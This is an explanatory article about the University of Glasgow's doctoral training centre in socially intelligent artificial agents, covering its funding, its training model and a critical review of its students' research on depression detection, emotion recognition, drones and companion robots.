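# The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents at the University of Glasgow

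## What is the Glasgow centre, and what is a socially intelligent artificial agent?

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents, also called SOCIAL, is a PhD programme at the University of Glasgow. It trains students in computing and psychology to study artificial agents. These are robots, on-screen characters, voice assistants and text systems that interact with people. Alessandro Vinciarelli, a computer scientist, led the bid for the centre's funding and became its director. Stacy Marsella, from Glasgow's Institute of Neuroscience and Psychology, became co-director. Monika Harvey, a psychologist, co-wrote the bid. The university's notices from 2019 list Harvey as both co-director and "Associate Director". Harvey was co-director by June 2021, according to the University of Glasgow's *Update from Social AI CDT* (2021).

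A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) is a publicly funded programme that admits PhD students in yearly groups and trains them together. The funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), is a public body made up of the UK's seven research councils, Research England and the innovation agency Innovate UK.

On 21 February 2019 the University of Glasgow announced in *New funding for AI doctoral training centre* (2019) that SOCIAL would train 50 PhD students and was one of 16 new AI centres at 14 British universities. The university's *UKRI CDT AI Award* (2019) puts the training grant at £4.9 million. Both notices value the whole round at £200 million, which is a rounded figure. UKRI contributed £100 million, the universities £23 million, and outside partners such as AstraZeneca, Google, Rolls-Royce and NHS trusts £78 million, some of it in kind. In *How we work in artificial intelligence*, UKRI dates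 the investment to 2018 and expects it to train around 1,000 students over eight years, which is about £100,000 of UKRI money per student. Glasgow's grant is close to that average, at £98,000 per student, but with 50 students SOCIAL was a little smaller than the average centre in the round.

### How a socially intelligent agent works

Glasgow's announcement defines artificial social intelligence, or Social AI, as the branch of AI that tries to enable agents to deal with their users' attitudes, intentions, feelings, personality and expectations. The centre focuses on interaction with people. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024), by researchers elsewhere, uses a broader definition that covers agents that sense, reason about, learn from and respond to the feelings, behaviour and thinking of others, whether people or machines.

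Most of the work consists of guessing someone's state of mind from a recording, and a Glasgow system for testing young children is one example. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean how a child perceives the relationship with a parent or other caregiver, and they classify it as secure or insecure. In one standard test, the Manchester Child Attachment Story Task, a child is given the beginnings of five mildly stressful stories, such as waking from a nightmare, and finishes each one with two dolls. The test needs a specially trained professional, so few children take it. *Automating the Administration and Analysis of Psychiatric Tests* (Roffo, Vo and colleagues, 2019) describes the School Attachment Monitor, a machine that runs the test by itself, and reports a trial with 120 children aged five to nine in primary schools. Vinciarelli co-wrote the paper, but it came out less than three months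 after the award, so it is part of the research that led to the centre and not the centre's own output.

The first step is to record. The Monitor uses a single camera pointed at the child's upper body. Other systems use microphones, badges that detect who is standing near whom, or sensors for blood pressure and skin conductivity. The choice of sensors limits all later analysis. For example, a system that does not record the eyes cannot analyse gaze. In *Social signal processing*, a survey of the field, Vinciarelli, Pantic and Bourlard (2009) also pointed out a trade-off. Sensors attached to the body give cleaner data but change how people behave, while cameras and microphones disturb people less but produce data that is harder for software to analyse.

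Next the software has to find the person and pick out behavioural cues, which are short, observable changes such as a smile, a nod or a raised voice. In the Monitor, a program estimates the position of the child's joints in every frame of video. A second stage reduces these positions to 13 numbers about the hands, including where they are, how far apart they are, how fast they move and accelerate, and how much of the time each is in view. Roffo and colleagues took these measures from psychiatric practice. For instance, assessors look at whether the two dolls touch, and the distance between the hands is a rough stand-in for that.

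The next step, inference, depends on human judgement. Four people who had taken the assessors' training course watched the recordings and rated each child as secure, insecure or impossible to assess, settling disagreements by discussion. Roffo and colleagues trained a neural network on all but one of the labelled children, used it to classify the remaining child, and repeated this for every child. The network labels each stretch of about 16 seconds of video, and the child receives whichever label is more common.

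Fifteen of the 120 children did not play with the dolls or press the button that moves the test along. For the other 105, the network's label matched the human judges' in 87 cases, or 82.8% (one table in the paper prints 80.2%, which does not fit the count). This was better than guessing in proportion to how common each label was, which would have given 50.8%, but most of the errors were on the insecure children, whom the tool is meant to find. The paper gives a precision of 67.4% and a recall of 91.2%, where precision is the share of flagged children who really are insecure and recall is the share of insecure children whom the network flags. These figures match 87 correct answers only if the paper has swapped precision and recall. In that case, the network identified 31 of the 46 insecure children, missed 15, and wrongly flagged 3 secure ones. Roffo and colleagues report that the network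 was more accurate on secure children and suggest that this may be because the training data contained more secure examples.

They also judged how strong each guess was by how many of the 16-second stretches agreed with each other. The 68 children with the highest agreement were all labelled correctly, so a clinic could in principle accept those labels and send the other children to a human expert. But the cut-off comes from the same 105 children, and Roffo and colleagues concede that a confident answer could still be wrong. Extra types of data do not guarantee a better guess either. A later Glasgow thesis, *Attachment recognition in school-age children through multimodal analysis*, used facial expression, tone of voice and words from the same test and reached at most 75% accuracy.

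Such a percentage measures how often the network's output matches the judgements of trained people who watched the same video. The network learns to reproduce those judgements and has no access to the child's inner state. If the judges share a blind spot, the network will learn it too, and the accuracy figure will not reveal it.

The last two steps are to choose a response and to express it, and here the Monitor hardly counts as an agent. When the child presses the button, the screen plays the next clip of an actor giving instructions, whatever the child has just done. The analysis happens separately and doesn't affect the conversation. A robot has to use its analysis to choose its response. *MuMMER* (Foster, Craenen and colleagues, 2019) described a Glasgow-led, EU-funded robot for a shopping mall that combined cameras and microphones, the interpretation of social signals, conversation,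 reasoning about the other person's perspective and the layout of the space, and the planning of its own movements. Each of these parts can fail separately, and if the robot misreads a shopper early on, the mistake affects what it does next.

Designers of artificial agents have to consider expression because people respond to a machine's face and voice as well as its words. Anthropomorphism usually means seeing human qualities in a machine, or designing a machine to invite this. Making a machine more human does not always make it better. Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip, of Glasgow's School of Computing Science, used augmented-reality headsets to lay five kinds of face and five kinds of sound over a cushion-like robot with a tail, and asked 24 volunteers to rank the combinations. According to Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), the volunteers found emotions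 easier to read in human-like sounds but liked animal sounds more. They said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. The sample is small and the article mentions no link with the training centre. Still, the difference between what the volunteers said they wanted and what they chose is a good reason to test such designs on people instead of asking for their opinions.

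### From social signal processing to Social AI

The idea is older than the centre. Vinciarelli, then at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, wrote the 2009 survey with Maja Pantic and Hervé Bourlard. It covers social signal processing, then a young field, which aims to enable computers to sense and understand human social signals. The survey separates cues from signals. A cue is something a camera or microphone can pick up, like crossed arms or a burst of laughter. A social signal is what the cues together convey about someone's attitude to the situation, such as attention or disagreement.

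The relation between the two is messy. The same silence may mean that a speaker is struggling with a difficult idea, planning the next sentence, showing respect, or pointedly ignoring somebody. Vinciarelli and colleagues therefore made understanding context a separate part of the problem, to come after detecting cues. They also had evidence that the effort was worthwhile. In research they cite, judges assessed the rapport between two people better from facial expressions alone than from words alone.

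They thought only some computers needed such skills. Booking a flight or trading shares works well enough without them. They gave teaching as an example of a task that does need them, since a good teacher notices when pupils are lost and explains things differently. They expected that a machine able to sense and adapt to social signals would seem more natural, effective and trustworthy to people. However, a machine can seem trustworthy while giving bad advice.

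Vinciarelli brought the subject with him when he moved to Glasgow. *Mobile Social Signal Processing*, by Vinciarelli, Murray-Smith and Bourlard, introduced the first international workshop on applying these methods to phones and wearable devices. Vinciarelli and Roderick Murray-Smith were both in Glasgow's computing department. According to QuantIC's *Seminar on 08 July* (2025), a notice for a talk by Vinciarelli, Glasgow's work on Social AI began in 2010 and culminated in the doctoral centre, the only AI training centre of this kind that the university had won by then. Guha (2026), another Glasgow computer scientist, still described the same basic scheme in the talk *Building Socially Intelligent AI*, in which machines combine cues from several channels, infer a person's internal state and respond accordingly, now with deep learning.

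### What the centre set out to study

SOCIAL CDT's *SOCIAL Centre for Doctoral Training* (2019) lists the centre's four research aims for academics proposing PhD projects. The first is to work out the principles that govern how people and artificial agents interact, in thought, behaviour and bodily reactions. The second is to use those principles to build agents that people find believable and effective as partners. The third is to fit agents into larger technical systems and infrastructure, where they can have more effect. The fourth is to find out how people respond to such agents in everyday life. Every project had to serve at least one of these aims. At least half of its topic also had to fall within the remit of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of UKRI's seven councils, so a purely psychological thesis would presumably not have qualified.

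The aims depend on one another, and the second seems the most vulnerable because it assumes that the first will produce principles reliable enough to build on. Researchers can pursue the first and fourth without a finished agent by using what they call a Wizard of Oz study, in which participants think they are dealing with a working AI while the researchers prepare or control its replies. This lets an experimenter decide exactly how polite, how human-like or how often wrong the "AI" will be, and change one of these at a time. Such studies measure people's reactions to a supposed AI, so they do not show what any real system can do. In November 2020 the University of Glasgow announced a dedicated space for experiments with people and artificial agents, with one area for planning and analysis and another for the experiments themselves (*Research Hub, a space for SOCIAL*, 2020).

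None of SOCIAL's four aims mentions safety or trust, whereas two centres from the same round have trustworthy AI as their stated subject. The first, Safe and Trusted AI, belongs to King's College London and Imperial College London. King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) calls a system safe if someone can give an assurance about its behaviour, and trusted if people can have confidence in its decisions and the reasons for them. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence's *PhD programme* pursues both through symbolic AI, which represents a system's reasoning in an explicit language that people can read and check. The second, ART-AI at Bath, stands for accountable, responsible and transparent AI. The University of Bath's *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable responsible and transparent AI* (2019)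 promised at least 60 PhDs for a mixture of engineers, social scientists and policy experts, with ethics at the centre of the training. The two centres' finished theses mostly reflect this focus. STAI CDT's *Theses* includes work on verifying neural networks and on deception by AI agents, and ART-AI lists theses on AI governance and value alignment, alongside others on drones and artificial limbs. Glasgow's focus is on what makes an agent believable to the person interacting with it, which is different from making the agent trustworthy. The work of the three centres does overlap in places. Hana Kopecka's thesis at Safe and Trusted AI examined how the characteristics of users and robots affect which explanations people prefer, and Joshua Tenn's at Bath dealt with bias in the way people take advice from an AI.

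## How does the centre train its students, and what has become of the programme?

Students at the Glasgow centre take a four-year "integrated" PhD, with a year of taught courses followed by three years of research. The courses are worth 120 credits, about as much as the taught part of a British master's degree, and students also work out the details of their PhD project during that year. In the remaining three years, the centre sets aside 10–20% of their working time for further training, mostly in skills that companies, charities and public bodies look for. This takes up four to seven of the 36 months and leaves 29 to 32 for the thesis, or fewer if the student also spends several months at a company on unrelated work.

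The centre admits graduates in any relevant subject, including psychology, linguistics, mathematics and engineering. The taught year gives students some time to learn what they may never have done before, such as running an experiment on people if they studied computing, or training a neural network if they studied psychology.

### How a project is made

Supervisors write the projects before the students apply. On 5 and 6 December 2019 the centre brought academics and companies together in Glasgow to draft projects for the following autumn. Each proposal summarised the aims, methods, timetable and likely impact in 400 to 500 words. It also had to name the company most likely to provide money or resources and the one most likely to take the student as an intern. The centre's directors then checked that each project was eligible.

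According to the University of Glasgow's *15 interdisciplinary PhD studentships offered by our SOCIAL CDT* (2020), the event led to around 20 projects for up to 15 places. Applicants named their three preferred projects, and the centre assigned each successful applicant a project on admission. Students who join this way start with supervisors who have already agreed to work together, but they have little say in choosing their research question.

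The centre allows two types of project. In an "interdisciplinary co-creation" project, one supervisor comes from a list of mostly computer scientists and the other from a list of psychologists and a few researchers in business and critical studies. For example, Stephen Brewster from computing and Monika Harvey from psychology proposed using augmented reality to help inexperienced cyclists notice dangerous traffic. An "industrial co-creation" project needs only one academic supervisor, plus a company. The rules for this type do not require a second discipline, so they would allow a computer scientist and a software firm to supervise a student without a psychologist.

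### What the companies contribute

The centre started with 16 "industrial partners", including Microsoft, Dyson, Telefónica and the robot maker Furhat Robotics, but also SICSA, an alliance of Scottish universities' computing departments. By February 2022 there were 14, according to SIGdial's *Apply now for a PhD in Social AI* (2022), a copy of the centre's call for applicants. Two months later the University of Glasgow announced three new partners, Intel, Humatics and Nokia Bell Labs, in *The SOCIAL AI CDT began 2022 with its fourth, student cohort recruitment* (2022). That would make 17, the number on a later version of the centre's home page, Social AI CDT's *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Socially Intelligent Artificial Agents*.

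Partners help to design projects, lend resources and host students for visits of three to six months. In 2019 SOCIAL CDT told supervisors that students "must" visit the partners that had agreed to host them. The centre pays for a visit if the company has not promised to, so being a partner can cost a company very little.

The first two placements that the University of Glasgow announced were in spring 2022, two and a half years after the first students arrived. The pandemic presumably explains much of the delay. One placement was at Koa Health, one of the centre's partners, and the other was at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies.

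Other centres had similar trouble, according to UKRI's (2023) summary of a July 2022 meeting where representatives of all 16 AI centres compared experiences. They complained that companies make commitments at the start and then fail to keep them, and that the centres cannot enforce them. Disputes over intellectual property delayed internships, international students had visa problems, and some students did not want to interrupt their research. Because the representatives were describing their own programmes, their complaints are more believable than their praise.

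### How many students came, and what they cost

| Year of entry | Places advertised | Students who started |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | not known | about 7 |
| 2020 | up to 15 | 13 |
| 2021 | not known | 10 |
| 2022 | up to 10 | not known |
| 2023 | up to 14 | not known |

The figure for 2020 comes from the University of Glasgow's *New student cohort and External Engagement Manager for SOCIAL AI CDT* (2020). The university's *An update from SOCIAL AI* (2021) reports 10 new students and a total of 30, which implies that about seven started in 2019, or slightly more if anyone had left. A small first cohort is to be expected, since the students had to start only months after the award.

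Recruitment was not easy in the second year either. In May 2020 the centre set a second deadline with up to 10 places still open, according to the University of Glasgow's *Second application deadline for interdisciplinary PhD studentships offered by our SOCIAL CDT* (2020). By 2022 it had more than 135 applications for up to 10 places, its best round up to then. The last call, the University of Glasgow's *Social AI CDT*, offered up to 14 places for September 2023. The centre then stopped recruiting because it was full, and SICSA's *PhD Opportunities* now lists it as closed to applicants.

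The target of 50 students was also the funder's minimum. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which ran the competition for UKRI, gave this minimum in slides for a June 2018 applicant briefing (EPSRC, 2021). To reach 50, Glasgow needed 20 more students from the last two intakes, for which it advertised up to 24 places. It probably met or came close to the target, but the university's announcements do not give the final number. From late 2021 the centre also took "aligned" students, PhD students who join a cohort's activities without having been recruited by the centre, and any later total would need to count them separately.

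Most of the grant's £98,000 per planned PhD goes to students' living allowances. At the 2022 call's rate of £15,840 a year, four years of allowance cost £63,360, leaving under £35,000 per student for fees, research costs, travel, courses and staff. The £98,000 does not include whatever the university and the companies added, including supervisors' time.

It also counts planned PhDs, and some students never finish. EPSRC (2021) reviewed all the doctoral training it funds and found that 75% of its students submit a thesis. Students at training centres were slightly less likely to do so, and EPSRC had heard that some leave early for jobs with industrial partners. At a rate of 75%, Glasgow would produce 37 or 38 theses at about £130,000 each, though its actual rate could be higher or lower.

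SOCIAL CDT expects students to finish within four years unless there is a documented reason for delay. On that schedule, everyone who started between 2019 and 2022 should have finished by autumn 2026. The university has not announced how many have, how many left without a PhD, or what jobs the graduates found. Across all of engineering and the physical sciences, EPSRC reports that 40% of its doctoral graduates work in industry and 35% go on to academic careers, but students who have spent four years on psychology and computing may well choose differently.

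### Is it worth training students in cohorts?

The argument for a centre like Glasgow's is that few supervisors know both computing and psychology well enough to teach them. According to the University of Glasgow, Harvey said when the grant was announced that the training would go "well beyond the knowledge of individual supervisors". Students would also learn from each other.

There is little evidence that such centres produce better researchers. The best comparison comes from a Wellcome Trust programme of the 1990s, which Howgego and Jump (2012) describe in *Research intelligence*. It put neuroscience students at University College London through a four-year PhD much like those of today's centres. The trust compared them with people who had been offered a place but chose an ordinary PhD. Nine years after starting, the four-year students had published twice as many papers. Both groups had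 been good enough to get an offer, so picking better applicants is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the four-year students had an extra year, and people who turn down such a programme may want a different career.

Few centres can repeat this comparison, because few people turn down a place. Alison Rodger, who directed a centre at Warwick, tried to collect evidence for the model and found it "just about impossible" to say what the control group was. She noted that the centres' students might do well simply because the centres attract the strongest applicants. That would apply to Glasgow too, at least in 2022, when more than 13 people applied for each place.

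Adrian Sutton, who chaired a doctoral training centre at Imperial College London, told Howgego and Jump that training students in such centres cost 60% more than a traditional PhD. If that held for Glasgow, the same grant could have paid for about 80 ordinary PhDs. The gap has probably narrowed since 2012, because other PhDs have become longer. By 2019, EPSRC's general university grants supported students for just over three and a half years on average.

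The longer funding also means that an ordinary PhD student may get more time for research than a Glasgow student, who spends most of the first year on courses. Rodger, though "fanatically in favour" of the centres, accepted that their multidisciplinary projects would never have the depth of a standard PhD. For some of the questions Glasgow studies, this may be worth accepting, because we learn little about how people respond to robots from testing a technically excellent robot in a badly designed experiment.

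Students told EPSRC that fixed training requirements were restrictive and took time from training they would rather have done. At the 2022 meeting, staff from the AI centres said that some students treat the first year as another master's degree and later lose interest in wider skills because they want to publish. Some centres had responded by cutting lectures and giving marks for journal clubs, in which students discuss research papers. The staff also worried that students could lose core AI skills if a centre pushed multidisciplinary work "for the sake of it".

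They were more positive about having two supervisors from different fields, provided that both are actively involved. EPSRC's students agreed that this helped only where the supervisors' roles were clear, and otherwise they had to resolve conflicting demands themselves. A university can pair a psychologist with a computer scientist for any PhD student without a special centre, at little extra cost. The centre adds the taught year and the company of other students.

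Glasgow's early students missed much of this in-person contact. The second cohort was inducted online in September 2020, and in April 2022 the University of Glasgow reported that some members of the first two cohorts were working together in person for the first time. By then the first cohort was well over halfway through the programme, so even a full set of results from those years would be a poor test of the training model.

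The centre gave its students other ways to meet people in the field. It had new laboratory space next to a virtual-reality suite, and in summer 2021 it held two online workshops, one on ethics and one on AI and mental health. The mental health workshop drew more than 170 registrations, according to the University of Glasgow. In 2025 two students, Benjamin Gutierrez Serafin and Emily Smith, helped staff teach an introduction to Social AI at an international summer school, according to the university's *GIST news update* (2025).

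### What happened after the first grant

UKRI reviews the centre every year and can close it early if it falls short. The centre evidently passed the early reviews, since Glasgow was still recruiting for 2023, but it did not receive a second grant. The university's announcements do not include the reviews' findings.

In 2023 UKRI ran a new competition for AI training centres. It invited 32 bids to the final stage, including two from Glasgow (UKRI, 2023). One, DigiEarth, was about AI for the environment, energy and farming. The other, Human RAISe, was the closest thing to a successor for the Social AI centre. Simone Stumpf, a computer scientist who had recently become one of the centre's supervisors, led the bid, and Vinciarelli and Harvey were on the team. Human RAISe would have trained 53 students, again with a taught first year, but it would have focused on responsible and trustworthy AI.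 The first of its four research themes was trustworthy collaboration between people and AI.

Neither bid won. At the end of October 2023 UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres, and Glasgow neither led nor was a partner in any of them. This agrees with the 2025 QuantIC notice, in which the Social AI centre was still Glasgow's only one.

UKRI did not explain its choices in the announcement, so the result does not show how it judged the first centre. Seven of the 16 directors from the 2018 round led bids that reached the final stage, and only three of them won. Elizabeth Black, the director of the Safe and Trusted AI centre, was among those who lost. In Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*, Paul Conway complained that an earlier centre's bid had also failed, despite a successful mid-term score and strong reviews of the new proposal.

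The Glasgow programme is therefore winding down as its students finish, but it has not closed. The centre scheduled a robotics hackathon for 23 and 24 September 2026 and its fourth workshop on artificial social intelligence for 25 September. Students who started in September 2023 have until autumn 2027 to complete their PhDs. That is about the same time as the last students at Bristol's centre from the same round, who the University of Bristol's *About the Centre* says will graduate in July 2027. Bristol won a successor centre and can keep recruiting, but any new PhD student in Social AI at Glasgow will need funding from elsewhere.

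## What have its students found about people and artificial agents?

Research at and around the Glasgow centre suggests that depression changes how people move their lips and tongue when they speak, and that people have several reasons for keeping their distance from a drone, which can conflict. It is less clear how much of this work belongs to the centre. Two speech studies from 2026 list the centre's grant only as support for Alessandro Vinciarelli, the director, and not for the lead authors. Two theses from 2025, by Robin Bretin on drones and Jacqueline Borgstedt on comforting robots, list EPSRC as their funder. EPSRC ran the competition that funded the centre, and all four supervisors also supervised or proposed projects there, so Bretin and Borgstedt may well have been among its students. But EPSRC funds many other PhDs, and the university's records of the two theses do not mention the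 centre.

### Machines that read people

Psychiatrists diagnose depression mostly by talking to people, and researchers would like to give them measurable signs as well. Speech is a good candidate because any phone can record it, and clinicians noticed a century ago that depressed patients tend to speak slowly and monotonously. In *Depression Markers in Speech*, Altalhi, Guha and Vinciarelli (2026) investigated whether the movements that produce speech also differ in depressed people. They used recordings of 118 Italian speakers, 64 of whom psychiatrists had diagnosed with depression. Most read an Aesop fable aloud and answered questions about everyday life.

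The researchers had only the sound, so they estimated the movements from it. They used recordings of 46 other people who had spoken while an X-ray machine tracked small pellets attached to their lips and tongues. A neural network learned from these recordings to turn sound into six measurements, such as the gap between the lips. On speakers held back for testing, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.82 with the true values.

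For each recording, this gives six curves that describe how the mouth moved. Altalhi and colleagues calculated three properties of the curves:

- The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how unpredictable the movements are. The program looks for moments when the mouth was in nearly the same state and checks how fast the movements that follow drift apart.
- The correlation dimension measures how varied they are. The program counts the share of pairs of states that lie within a distance ρ of each other. If that share grows in proportion to ρ^D, the dimension is D, and a low D means that the mouth keeps to a narrower range of movement.
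- Sample entropy measures how often new patterns appear. If B pairs of short stretches match, and A pairs still match when each stretch is one step longer, the entropy is −ln(A/B). Repetitive movement gives a low value.

The table converts each reported effect size into the chance that a depressed speaker and a control speaker, each picked at random, differ in the direction shown. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

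| Property | In depressed speakers | Reading aloud | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | higher | 75% | 62% |
| Variety | lower | 75% | 68% |
| New patterns | lower | 69% | 67% |

The depressed speakers' movements are both less predictable and more repetitive than the controls'. Altalhi and colleagues explain that the measures capture different things, and suggest that depression disturbs the coordination of movement. Recording length, which could also affect such measures, is unlikely to explain the results, because the depressed speakers took longer than the controls over the fable but spoke for less time in the interview, and the differences in movement go the same way in both.

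The main weakness is that the researchers never measured a depressed speaker's mouth. The network learned from English speakers, and its errors might differ between the two Italian groups. The groups are also less well matched than the paper implies, since men made up 34% of the depressed readers but 22% of the controls. Among women, 45 of the 54 comparisons were statistically significant, compared with 10 among men. Most of that gap is probably due to the larger number of women, because when the researchers repeated the analysis with only 32 women, to match the number of men, just 3 comparisons were significant. They still conclude that the differences are more pronounced in women, which these data cannot establish.

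In *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of detector on 52 Mandarin speakers, 23 of them patients with depression. The detector, first developed on Italian speech, takes 32 acoustic values, including loudness and pitch, every hundredth of a second. It labels each stretch of a little over a second as depressed or not, and its estimate for the speaker is the share of stretches labelled depressed. It combines each speaker's reading of the same fable with their answers to six positive, six neutral and six negative interview questions.

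The best F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 89.6%. With 23 patients among the 52 people, that corresponds to about five mistakes, so one or two more would have lowered the score noticeably. Emotional questions worked better than neutral ones, and positive and negative questions worked about equally well. Tao and colleagues conclude that the strength of an emotion matters more than whether it is pleasant. That is plausible, but they sorted the questions by pleasantness and did not vary strength separately.

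Tao and colleagues also call the approach "universally applicable", which is too strong for a method tried only on Italian and Mandarin. Even if a method works in two languages, a model trained on one may not work on the other. They cite a model trained on English that was only 48.7% accurate on Mandarin.

The researchers also had recordings of brain activity from 33 people as they looked at emotional faces. The detector's estimates correlated with certain brain rhythms, which the researchers present as biological validation. This is weak evidence because, if patients differ from healthy people in both speech and brain activity, the two will correlate across a mixed group even if they are otherwise unrelated.

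Neither study is close to producing a usable screening test. Both compare patients with healthy people, so neither shows whether a detector would confuse depression with exhaustion, anxiety or a neurological illness that affects speech. Depression is also much rarer in the population than in these samples. Altalhi and colleagues cite a World Health Organization figure of 5.7% of adults. If a detector caught 90% of depressed people and correctly cleared 90% of everyone else, then among 1,000 adults it would flag 51 of the 57 who are depressed and 94 who are not. Nearly two in three of the people it flagged would not be depressed.

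### Do faces and voices reveal feelings?

Stacy Marsella, the centre's first co-director, co-wrote the best-known objection to this kind of research. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) is a five-author review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. The review reports that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation. The same expression can also accompany several emotions, or none, as when someone scowls in concentration. A program that detects scowls perfectly may therefore still misjudge whether someone is angry.

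Researchers in social signal processing reply that the answer is to use context, as Vinciarelli urged in a 2009 survey, and to combine several signals. This is reasonable in principle, since we also rely on the situation and on what people say when we judge how they feel, but the results are mixed.

Tao and colleagues give it some support. The detector did better when the researchers knew a question was emotional, which is a simple form of context. But they chose the questions themselves, and a detector used in ordinary conversation would have to work out the context on its own.

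More signals help only if they carry different information. In *Touch and Tell* (2024), a study without a known link to Glasgow, 28 people used touch to convey ten emotions to a robot, which recorded pressure and sound. They were fairly consistent overall, but they agreed poorly on how to convey some emotions, and some pairs of emotions similar in intensity or pleasantness did not differ significantly. They were also trying to make their emotions clear, so spontaneous feelings would presumably be harder to read. At Glasgow, the thesis on children's attachment combined face, voice and words but did no better than the earlier system that tracked only the hands.

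The depression studies partly avoid the objection because they compare speech with a diagnosis rather than trying to read a passing feeling. A diagnosis is a better standard than observers' judgments of emotion, but it is not fully independent of speech, because psychiatrists listen to their patients when they make it. For now, I think the case for measuring signs of a diagnosed condition is much stronger than the case for reading emotions in everyday life.

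Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the ban does not cover analysing the wording of an email. The Act also does not count pain or tiredness as emotions. Its preamble gives much the same reasons as Barrett and her co-authors, including limited reliability and variation between cultures and situations.

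Systems for detecting depression at work or in schools remain banned despite the medical exception, according to non-binding guidelines the European Commission issued in February 2025. An employer could not rely on the exception to run a depression detector on staff calls, though a clinic might lawfully use similar software as an approved medical device. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for research. It is not law in the UK, but a British company selling an emotion recognition system in the EU would have to comply.

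### How people react to machines

*Beyond boundaries* (Bretin, 2025) reports five studies of how close people let drones come. Most used virtual drones that people saw through a headset, so Bretin could change the drone's face, height or cargo without the risk of hurting anyone.

People treat a drone partly as a social being. In *Co-existing with a drone*, Bretin, Cross and Khamis had 45 people walk around a virtual drone to reach coloured papers in a room. Twenty-three had heard a social description of the drone and 22 a technical one. Those who heard the social description rated the drone as warmer but on average kept further away from it. They may have been giving it personal space, as they would a stranger, but distance alone doesn't show whether they were being polite or felt uneasy. People also came closer the higher the drone flew.

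In another study, the drone had a digital face that looked happy, angry or sad, with eyes that followed the participant or looked away. Participants greeted it, asked it for a letter and walked around it to a screen. Bretin, Khamis and colleagues report in *The Role of Drone's Digital Facial Emotions and Gaze* that participants came closer when the drone looked away. The emotions had more effect on people who were new to drones or had no negative attitude towards them. Reactions varied a lot. In the thesis, one participant's path hardly changed with the drone's expression, while another's changed clearly.

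People also keep their distance when they feel threatened. In *Do I run away?*, Bretin, Khamis and Cross compared people's reactions to a real drone and a virtual copy. The drone flew towards the participant at 0.25 or 1 metre per second, stopped 40 centimetres away and stayed there for a minute. Participants then rated six distances. In both settings, their discomfort rose once the drone was closer than 120 centimetres, and they rated 120 centimetres as closest to their ideal. This supports using virtual drones to compare designs, but the test was coarse. Participants could choose from only six distances, and agreement on the best one does not mean that they would react identically to real and virtual drones at every distance.

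In one study, 26 people moved boxes around a virtual room while a drone did the same. The drone sometimes carried a box that would explode if they touched it, and they kept further away from that box. When they had to compete, they walked faster and tended to pass closer to the drone, but the difference in distance was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that hurrying makes people take more risk.

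In the last study, participants did a memory task near a noisy virtual drone. The louder the drone was, the more agitated they felt and the further away they stood. Participants who felt more agitated also tended to stand further away, with a correlation of 0.64. The reported statistics imply that there were about 30 participants. The same drone seemed louder to them when the task was harder.

Bretin combines these results in a model in which people weigh social norms, danger, their current task and their own level of agitation. The model explains some puzzling behaviour, such as wanting to approach a drone and keep away from it at the same time. But because these four factors can have opposing effects, the model can explain almost any distance people keep from a drone once it has been measured. A better test would be to predict how people will react to a new drone before running the experiment,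 preferably outside a laboratory, since the centre's fourth aim was to learn about everyday life.

Borgstedt (2025), in *Touching technologies*, studied how to design companion robots that feel real and give comfort, with one supervisor from computing and one from psychology. The related paper *Soothing Sensations* (Borgstedt, Macdonald and colleagues, 2024) examined a robot with a vibrating heartbeat, and *Uncanny Touch?* (Borgstedt, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026) investigated how lifelike touch affects people's view of a robot. Both questions matter to designers, because a heartbeat that makes a robot seem more alive might comfort one person and disturb another.

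### Persuasion, perspective-taking and other projects

Several students with a documented place at the centre work on other kinds of reaction. Elena Minucci is building a persuasive AI to help people live more sustainably, and is interested in why people who care about the environment often do not act on that concern. Amelie Voges studies whether letting people customise a social robot strengthens their relationship with it. Cristina Fiani works on protecting children in social virtual reality and helping parents oversee them, according to REPHRAIN's *Cristina Fiani*, a profile from a British research centre on online harms. These are research aims, so they do not show whether the persuasion, customisation or protection works.

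The centre's advertised projects are also proposals, including one for an on-screen agent that would encourage people to eat less meat. The agent would chat with users to find out what holds each of them back, such as taste, a lack of cooking skills or the habits of people around them, and adapt its suggestions. The student would start from a recipe recommender that Marsella and two colleagues had already built, then test the new agent on users. The promised result was "long-lasting behaviour change", which would be hard to show in a PhD with under three years for research. People may tell a friendly agent that they intend to eat differently but not do so, so the student would need to track their meals over months and compare the agent with an ordinary recipe app.

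*Digital user representations and perspective taking in mediated communication*, a proposal listed on FindAPhD, was about how people work out one another's point of view when they communicate through technology. The psychologist Dale Barr and the computer scientist Mary Ellen Foster were to supervise it. Another project would have used brain scans to study why almost-human characters make people uncomfortable. Participants would have learned to change their own brain activity while looking at such characters, so that the researchers could test whether the activity causes the discomfort or only accompanies it.

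## When do people trust an AI teammate, and should they?

Trust in an AI is useful only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. Reliability is the share of cases in which the AI's advice is correct. Researchers who study human–AI teams, in which people work on a shared task with an AI presented as a teammate, ask whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the AI's reliability. People overtrust an AI when they rely on it more than its reliability justifies, and undertrust it when they ignore its good advice.

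In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, participants overtrusted a robot guide. During a simulated emergency, all of them followed it, including those who had just watched it fail to find its way. Many explained that guiding people in an emergency was the robot's job.

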